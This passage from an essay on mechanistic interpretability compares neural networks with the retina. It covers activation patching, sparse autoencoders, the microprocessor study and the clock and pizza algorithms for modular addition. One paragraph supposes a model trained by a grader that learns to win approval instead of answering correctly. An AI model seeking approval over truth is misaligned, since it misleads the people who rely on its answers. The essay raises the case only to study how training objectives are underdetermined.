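The premise that the same problems arise in artificial networks is the most important and the hardest to judge. Exact causal tests count against it. Reading an artificial network's weights would immediately distinguish the two circuits in the earlier example, which had the same output although only one contained an OFF unit. Researchers can also disable every combination of a few components under identical conditions. Physiologists have not managed this for the five possible sources of a starburst cell's preference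 for outward motion.

This advantage has limits. Thirty components have more than a billion combinations, so researchers still have to decide which to test. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that activation patching, which replaces some activations with those from another input, can give different results depending on how researchers alter the input and measure the effect.

Three problems remain even with exact tests. The first is that the same activations can be described exactly in more than one way. Suppose two units have activations of 3 and 4. One researcher can describe this as two features, one per unit, with strengths 3 and 4. Another can describe it as a single feature of strength 5, with weights of 0.6 on the first unit and 0.8 on the second, since 5 × 0.6 = 3 and 5 × 0.8 = 4. A sparse autoencoder would tend to produce the second description because it uses fewer numbers, but that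 preference comes from the method rather than the network.

Recording more activations and running more interventions can show which description works better for a given purpose, but the researcher has to choose that purpose. The 2026 paper *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* notes that the field does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description" and calls for theorists to help supply one. Hu and colleagues report that separately trained sparse autoencoders can learn different individual features, while the broader spaces those features occupy remain similar. They suggest treating the choice of unit, feature or circuit as a hypothesis that later evidence may overturn.

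Language models also have too many possible inputs to test them all. They process text as tokens, which are words or word fragments, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of just 20 tokens. Researchers with the weights are better off than physiologists because they can sometimes work out what a circuit would do with inputs they have never tried. In practice, they usually study a circuit on a chosen set of prompts. Joshi and colleagues cite a circuit that proved brittle when the inputs changed.

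A test set can also hide the difference between two properties that a feature might track. If the cheerful texts are always about holidays and the gloomy ones about work, researchers cannot tell whether the feature tracks mood or topic. They have to suspect this confusion before they can fix it, but the fix, writing a gloomy text about a holiday, is much easier than any available to a physiologist studying a frog.

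The meaning of purpose also remains open, even though developers know the training objective. Every useful circuit in a model trained to predict the next word helped with that prediction, so developers cannot tell from the objective what any particular circuit is for. The objective can also fail to separate two goals. Suppose a grader rewards a model for correct answers and, throughout training, approves of exactly the correct ones. A tendency to answer correctly and a tendency to win approval would then earn the same reward, just as snapping at flies and snapping at dark dots feed a frog equally well when all the dots are flies.

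Researchers can at least test the model on questions where a wrong answer is likely to win approval. They can also repeat the training with a different grader, whereas nobody can rerun the frog's evolution. These experiments would show how the model behaves and which training conditions produced that behavior. They would not settle whether its "real" purpose lies in its training history or its present effects, because that depends on the definition of purpose.

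The conclusion about activations therefore holds, but mostly for reasons researchers could have found without studying the retina. It also doesn't imply that networks will stay mysterious. Researchers have a network's weights as well as its activations, and they can intervene on it exactly. These tools can settle many questions about mechanism once someone has stated the rival explanations precisely.

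### Whether vision networks resemble the retina

The comparison would be more useful if artificial networks divided up their work as the retina does. Dyballa, Rudzite and colleagues (2024), in *Population encoding of stimulus features along the visual hierarchy*, tested whether they do so for vision. They recorded 1,149 ganglion cells from mouse retinas and 640 neurons from the primary visual cortex of mice, using the same drifting stripes, dots and short lines as stimuli for both. They then mapped the neurons, placing those that responded to similar stimuli with similar timing close together.

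The ganglion cells formed clusters, and the receptive fields in several clusters were spaced as evenly as those of a single cell type. The cortical neurons formed a continuum, with preferences that changed gradually from one neighbourhood to the next. Two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16, were even more clustered than the retina. Dyballa and colleagues conclude that such networks are "more like big retinas than little brains". Two networks designed to model the mouse's visual system were also closer to the retina than to the cortex.

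The design of the networks explains part of this result. Most clusters in ResNet50 corresponded to sets of units that share a filter, which have to respond alike, much as ganglion cells of one type do. But the design does not require different sets to be so distinct, so the gaps between clusters are more informative. The stimuli were also limited, and Dyballa and colleagues only conjecture that richer stimuli would give the same result.

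The finding makes the retina a reasonable comparison for how image networks divide visual features among their units. It is weak evidence about mechanism, because different circuits can produce similar clusters. It also did not cover language models, whose features are often spread across many units.

### What interpretability researchers have taken from neuroscience

In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) list neuroscience methods among the possible ways to check that AI systems work as intended. They also hope that interpretability methods will help neuroscience in return. Vilas and colleagues, and Hu and colleagues, are more interested in the mistakes neuroscientists have made.

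Vilas and colleagues compare plans to explain artificial networks from their smallest parts upwards to the hope that a complete wiring map would explain the brain. They repeat another researcher's verdict that such mapping efforts "overpromised and underdelivered". One reason is that a circuit rarely corresponds to a single mental ability. Another is that researchers who claim to start without a theory still choose which parts to examine and which behaviours to test. Vilas and colleagues recommend studying several levels at once: the task, the algorithm, the basic operations and the parts of the network that perform them. A finding at one level then limits the possible explanations at the others.

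Hu and colleagues see interpretability research repeating the history of neuroscience. Neuroscientists first studied single neurons that responded to faces, then information spread across populations of neurons, and then how population activity changes over time. Interpretability researchers likewise began with single units that seemed to detect objects, and later found that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance.

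An experiment on mice shows how a well-chosen set of interventions can reveal organisation that recordings miss. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, neurons in the frontal cortex on both sides of its brain are active. The two sides might work separately, back each other up, or depend on each other. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity was disturbed but soon recovered. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. Either side could therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Silencing only one side would not have shown whether that side recovered on its own or with help from the other.

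Vilas and colleagues also argue that before trusting a method that finds a mechanism, researchers should ask how likely the method would be to reveal that the mechanism was absent if it were. They propose finding out by testing the method on systems whose design is already known.

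## Fully readable systems whose workings are still disputed

The MOS 6502 processor, which ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64, is such a system. Engineers know what every part of it does, and the Visual6502 group photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated the chip from this wiring and analysed it as neuroscientists would analyse a brain.

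### Neuroscience on a microchip

Jonas and Kording could read the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire while the simulated chip started up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They also knew that a good explanation would describe how the processor repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers.

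The researchers first removed the transistors one at a time. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. No transistor on the chip is specialised for a game, so it would be wrong to call any of these 385 a "Donkey Kong transistor". Each belongs to a simple component, such as an adder, that only some games needed while starting up.

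Recordings of the transistors were misleading in a similar way. Some transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but the five that Jonas and Kording present as examples have no direct role in setting that brightness. In a sample of 64 transistors, most pairs were nearly independent but the group as a whole was not, much as Schneidman and colleagues had found in salamander ganglion cells. Jonas and Kording also tested whether the past activity of one region of the chip helped to predict the activity of another, which revealed some real connections but also suggested communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. When they reduced the activity of the whole chip to six signals, some matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory, but this explained little about how the chip processes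 information.

An obvious objection is that these experiments were crude. Suppose that removing one transistor stops an adder from carrying. The adder still gets 1 + 2 right, because in binary 01 + 10 = 11 needs no carry, but it gets 1 + 1 wrong, because 01 + 01 = 10 does. A game that never needs the carry will still start and a game that needs it will not, so the experimenter learns only that the second game depends on the transistor. If the experimenter could choose which numbers the chip adds, they would see that the adder fails exactly when both numbers have a 1 in the same column, which points to the carry.

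Jonas and Kording concede much of this. They write that removing parts of the chip would have been more informative if it had repeated a single operation, and that the right structure would be fairly easy to test once somebody had proposed it. But they reply that neuroscientists can rarely make a brain do only one thing. The study is therefore good evidence that standard analyses of ordinary behaviour don't explain how a system works, however much data is collected. It is much weaker evidence about experiments designed to distinguish between rival explanations, such as those on direction selectivity in the retina.

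### Adding on a clock face

Nobody designs the algorithm inside a trained neural network, so there is no original design to check an explanation against. Researchers have therefore concentrated on very small networks that learn exact mathematical tasks. The most studied task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 8 + 6 gives 2 because the count restarts after 12.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised those pairs but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to answer nearly all of the others correctly. Researchers call this late,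 sudden improvement grokking.

The team worked out how the network did it. On a 12-hour clock, the same algorithm would add 8 and 6 as follows:

1. It turns each number into an angle, 240° for 8 and 180° for 6, and stores the sine and cosine of each.
2. It combines these into the sine and cosine of the summed angle, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The sum is 420°, which is the same direction as 60°.
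3. It scores each possible answer by the cosine of the gap between its own angle and 60°. The answer 2 is at 60° and scores 1, while 3 is at 90° and scores 0.87.

The gap between the best answer and its neighbours is small, so the network repeats the calculation on several circles, moving round each in steps of a different size. Suppose a second circle uses steps of 150° instead of 30°. On that circle, 2 again scores 1 but 3 scores −0.87. Over both circles, 2 has a total of 2, 3 has a total of 0, and no wrong answer has more than 1. The general formula for the score of an answer c to the sum a + b is

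Q(a, b, c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where each k is a frequency, meaning the number of places that each step moves round the circle, and αₖ is its weight. The network in the main experiment used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

This formula accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Nanda and colleagues found that removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly. They also measured the network's performance during training with only these five frequencies and without them, and found that the general method had been forming gradually before accuracy jumped. The jump came as training removed what the network had memorised.

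### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this the clock algorithm and reported that some networks use a different one. The clock algorithm has to multiply values from the two inputs, as in cos x cos y. A standard transformer can do this with attention, which lets the inputs determine how strongly each one counts. Zhong, Liu and colleagues also trained transformers with fixed attention, which can only add or average the two inputs before the next layer.

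The average of two points on a circle lies inside the circle. It still points in a direction that reveals the sum, but its distance from the centre depends on how far apart the two numbers are. The score in this "pizza" algorithm therefore has an extra factor:

Q(a, b, c) = |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Here p is the number of positions on the clock. With 12 positions and one circle, the correct answer gets these scores:

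| Sum | Correct answer | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 + 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 8 + 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 8 + 2 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

Numbers opposite each other on this circle average to its centre, so the pizza algorithm cannot use the circle to distinguish 8 + 2 from 7 + 1, although the answers differ.

The two formulas make different predictions, so Zhong and colleagues could test them, using clocks with 59 positions. In the fixed-attention network, the score of the correct answer depended strongly on the difference between the inputs. When the researchers kept only one circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores and the clock formula about 75%. The network was right 33% of the time with that one circle and 91% of the time with three, because each circle worked well on some inputs where the others did poorly.

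The pizza algorithm needs a step that doubles the angle of the averaged point. Zhong and colleagues ran every possible input through a layer of the network and confirmed that it did this, but they did not explain how. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that the neurons together approximate an integral by a sum, with each neuron supplying one term.

### One algorithm or two?

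McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and pizza methods are versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 11 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, it must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. The numbers in that range that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 4 are 2, 6 and 10. Only 2 is in both lists, so a number that meets both conditions must be 2. In the networks, each frequency favours a set of candidates in a similar but less exact way, and the correct answer is the one that all the frequencies favour.

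Under the theory, the number of frequencies should grow only with the logarithm of the number of positions, so squaring the number of positions should roughly double the number of frequencies. McCracken and colleagues trained clock, pizza and simpler networks on problems with many different numbers of positions, and logarithmic curves closely fitted the frequency counts. This tests the theory more strongly than fitting one network after the fact. But the team describes the shared algorithm as a template that different circuits can carry out, much as programmers can write the same search procedure with different data structures. Clocks and pizzas could therefore still differ in how they implement it.

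Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny even that difference. They downloaded one of Zhong's clock networks and one of the pizza networks, and analysed all the neurons with the same frequency together. In both networks, the inputs to these neurons formed a filled disc, the shape made by averaged points, whereas a true clock would produce only the rim. Neurons in both networks were also most active when the two numbers were close together, a pattern that had been thought to identify pizza networks. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, those with standard attention were almost indistinguishable from those with fixed attention. The team concludes that the pure clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

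The distinction is nevertheless still in use. *Grokking Can Be Steered*, from November 2026, sorts networks with one of Zhong's measures, the share of variability in the correct answer's score that remains when the difference between the inputs is fixed. Zhong's group had reported 0.85 for a clock and 0.17 for a pizza. Every network in the 2026 paper scored above 0.97, which makes them all clocks by this measure. The paper also shows that the wrong formula can easily fit well. The clock's formula explained 81% of the variance in artificial data from a perfect pizza, and the pizza's formula did equally well on data from a perfect clock.

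These findings need not conflict, because the disc describes what enters the neurons and the measure of variability describes the final scores. A network could begin with an average and still even out the scores later. Researchers have settled much about what the neurons compute, but whether that counts as one algorithm or two depends on how detailed the description of an algorithm should be.

A poor choice of description can also hide a mechanism. Networks that learned modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency, without the neat pattern seen in addition. Their activations were already readable, but the pattern appeared only when *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) relabelled the numbers. On a clock with 7 positions, for example, 2 is 3² (9 − 7 = 2) and 4 is 3⁴ (81 − 77 = 4). Multiplying 2 by 4 then means adding the exponents 2 and 4, which gives 3⁶ = 729, or 1 on this clock. When each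 number is labelled by its exponent, multiplication becomes addition on a circle again.

### Two explanations of shuffling

Researchers disagreed more sharply over a related task. There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards, and doing one rearrangement after another always gives one of the same 120. Mathematicians call a set of operations that combine in this way a group. The network receives two rearrangements and has to output the result of combining them.

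Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. This extends the clock algorithm, since adding two angles is the same as multiplying two rotation matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, copied the experimental set-up exactly but found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where each matrix is a single number.

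They proposed that the network works by elimination. Suppose a neuron checks whether the card that starts in position 1 ends in position 5. The first shuffle moves that card to middle position j, and the second moves the card in middle position k to position 5. The card goes from 1 to 5 only if j and k are the same. The neuron gives each middle position a value, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, and subtracts the value of k from the value of j. If the result is not 0, the card did not end in position 5. Together, the 25 combinations of starting and final position identify the shuffle.

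An ordinary neuron responds only to positive sums, so the network needs a second neuron to respond to negative ones. Stander and colleagues therefore replaced the neurons' usual function with the absolute value, which lets one neuron respond to both. Across 128 networks, accuracy remained perfect, and the average error measure used in training fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The matrix explanation gives no reason to expect this improvement. Also as predicted, reversing the sign of one input's signal reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it at 100%.

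*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but missed how the neurons work together. With four cards, the missing structure can be a tetrahedron. Each shuffle corresponds to a matrix that turns or reflects the tetrahedron, rearranging its four corners in the same way that the shuffle rearranges the cards. The neurons use the positions of these corners, so their weights fit both the matrix and elimination descriptions.

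In a more demanding test, the team then tried to use each explanation to prove that a network is accurate. They built an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculated how far the real network could depart from it. Suppose the idealised network always scores the right answer at least 3 points above any other. If the real network's departures can reduce that lead by at most 2 points, the right answer must still win, but if they could reduce it by 4, the proof fails.

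With the new explanation, the team proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks that combine shuffles of five cards. The proofs took about a third as long as trying every input. For roughly half the networks, the method guaranteed nothing, and in many of those the team could see that the network departed from the explanation. The team got no useful guarantee for any network from the elimination account. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this does not refute the account, because a proof can also fail when its estimate of the errors is too cautious.

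They also repeated Stander's interventions on a network they knew could not work by elimination, and the results went in the same direction as Stander's. So an explanation can correctly predict the results of interventions and still be wrong about the network. Later researchers seem to regard the dispute as over. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) describes this work as unifying the two accounts.

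*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) partly explains why networks learn these structures. It proves that training drives each neuron to specialise in one basic matrix description of the group, which in modular addition means a single frequency. For groups where the order of the inputs does not matter, such as modular addition, each neuron almost always settles on the frequency that was strongest at its random start. The proof covers any finite group, but only for a two-layer network that squares its neurons' inputs and trains on every possible pair.

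### Looking for the natural parts of a language model

Language models have no exact mathematical task that would suggest which parts to look for. Researchers often use sparse autoencoders, the networks that rebuild a model's activations from a long list of features, to find candidates. Training a sparse autoencoder means reducing

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

where x is the list of activations, x̂ is the rebuilt version, and S(f) is a penalty that rises as more features become active. The researcher chooses λ, which sets the strength of the penalty, and also the number of features available.

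If the features are the model's natural parts, these choices should not matter much once the list of features is long enough. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the features form a unique and complete set, and whether they can be broken down further. It compared autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 features, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model.

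In one test, researchers moved features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller one's set of features had been incomplete. Others made it worse because they duplicated information already there. In another test, the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the features themselves to see whether they would split into simpler parts. A feature for "Einstein" split into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

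The training penalty helps explain why larger autoencoders merge simple features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder can use six features, and a blue square activates two of them, "blue" and "square". A larger one can have nine features, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. If both rebuild the activations perfectly and each active feature adds λ to the penalty, the penalty is 2λ for the small autoencoder and λ for the large one. Training therefore favours "blue square" even though the model represents colour and shape separately.

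Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. They do not conclude that the features are useless, and they leave open whether a language model has any natural set of parts.

### How the test affects the explanation

Hu and colleagues note that activation patching, which copies some activations from one run of a model into another, can give different results depending on the set-up. For example, suppose a model's score for "Paris" is X × Y, where X indicates that the prompt names a country and Y indicates that the country is France. For a prompt about France, both are 1. A researcher can change "France" to "Italy" in the prompt, or add noise that reduces both signals to ½.

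| Altered run | Score before patching | After restoring X | After restoring Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Italy" (X = 1, Y = 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Noise (X = ½, Y = ½) | ¼ | ½ | ½ |

X seems irrelevant with "Italy" but as important as Y with noise. Both results are valid, because the first experiment tests what distinguishes France from Italy and the second tests what the model needs to produce "Paris" at all. The choice of measure also matters. If a patch raises the scores of "Paris" and "Rome" equally, it has a large effect on the score for "Paris" but none on its lead over "Rome".

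Liu and colleagues point out that the effect of patching one path through a network can depend on which other paths the researcher has patched. In a network with ten paths, each of the other nine may or may not be patched, which gives 2⁹ = 512 situations in which to measure the effect of patching any one path.

A network can have more than one circuit for the same ability, though researchers often hope to find a single one. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define circuits as the minimal parts of a network responsible for performing a given task. By this definition, if either of two components can produce the right answer alone, each is a circuit. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues counted the possible explanations of very small networks and found many circuits and many algorithms that passed the same tests.

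Even a network with two hidden units can be explained in two ways. Suppose it must output "yes" when exactly one of two switches, a and b, is on. Its hidden units are h₁ = max(0, a + b) and h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1), and it outputs "yes" if h₁ − 2h₂ is greater than ½.

| Switches on | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − 2h₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | No |

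In the logical explanation, h₁ means "at least one is on", h₂ means "both are on", and the network answers yes if the first is true and the second is false. In the arithmetical explanation, h₁ counts the switches that are on, h₂ counts any beyond the first, and the network subtracts twice the second number from the first. If a researcher patches h₁ from any input into a run with any other, both explanations predict the right yes or no. They differ only in their predictions of the number behind the answer. With h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0, that number is 2, as the arithmetical explanation predicts. The logical explanation predicts 1, because under it an h₁ of 1 means the same as an h₁ of 2.

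### Explanations that held up

Some explanations of language models have held up when researchers used a different method. Given a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small continues with "Mary". In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this to a group of attention heads. Some copy the correct name to the output, and others lower the probability of the word the model is about to predict, apparently to moderate its confidence. According to Leask and colleagues, other researchers later found the same circuit using sparse autoencoders. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm stayed much the same during training, or in larger models, while the components implementing it changed. An explanation of the algorithm can therefore be more stable than a list of components.

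The findings about clock arithmetic in small networks also partly hold in a much larger model. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports that Sheridan Feucht and colleagues found a single mechanism for adding months, weekdays and hours in Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta. The mechanism is made of circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 numbers, which is more economical than having a separate circle for each task, with 12, 7 and 24 positions. To find the month five months after August, such a mechanism can add 8 and 5 as ordinary decimal numbers to get 13, which the model must then turn into January.

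This gives researchers a reason to expect the model to answer new sums correctly, which a list of past successes would not. The expectation holds only while the model uses the mechanism and the mechanism controls the answer. Researchers can check both by intervening on the circles during new tasks.
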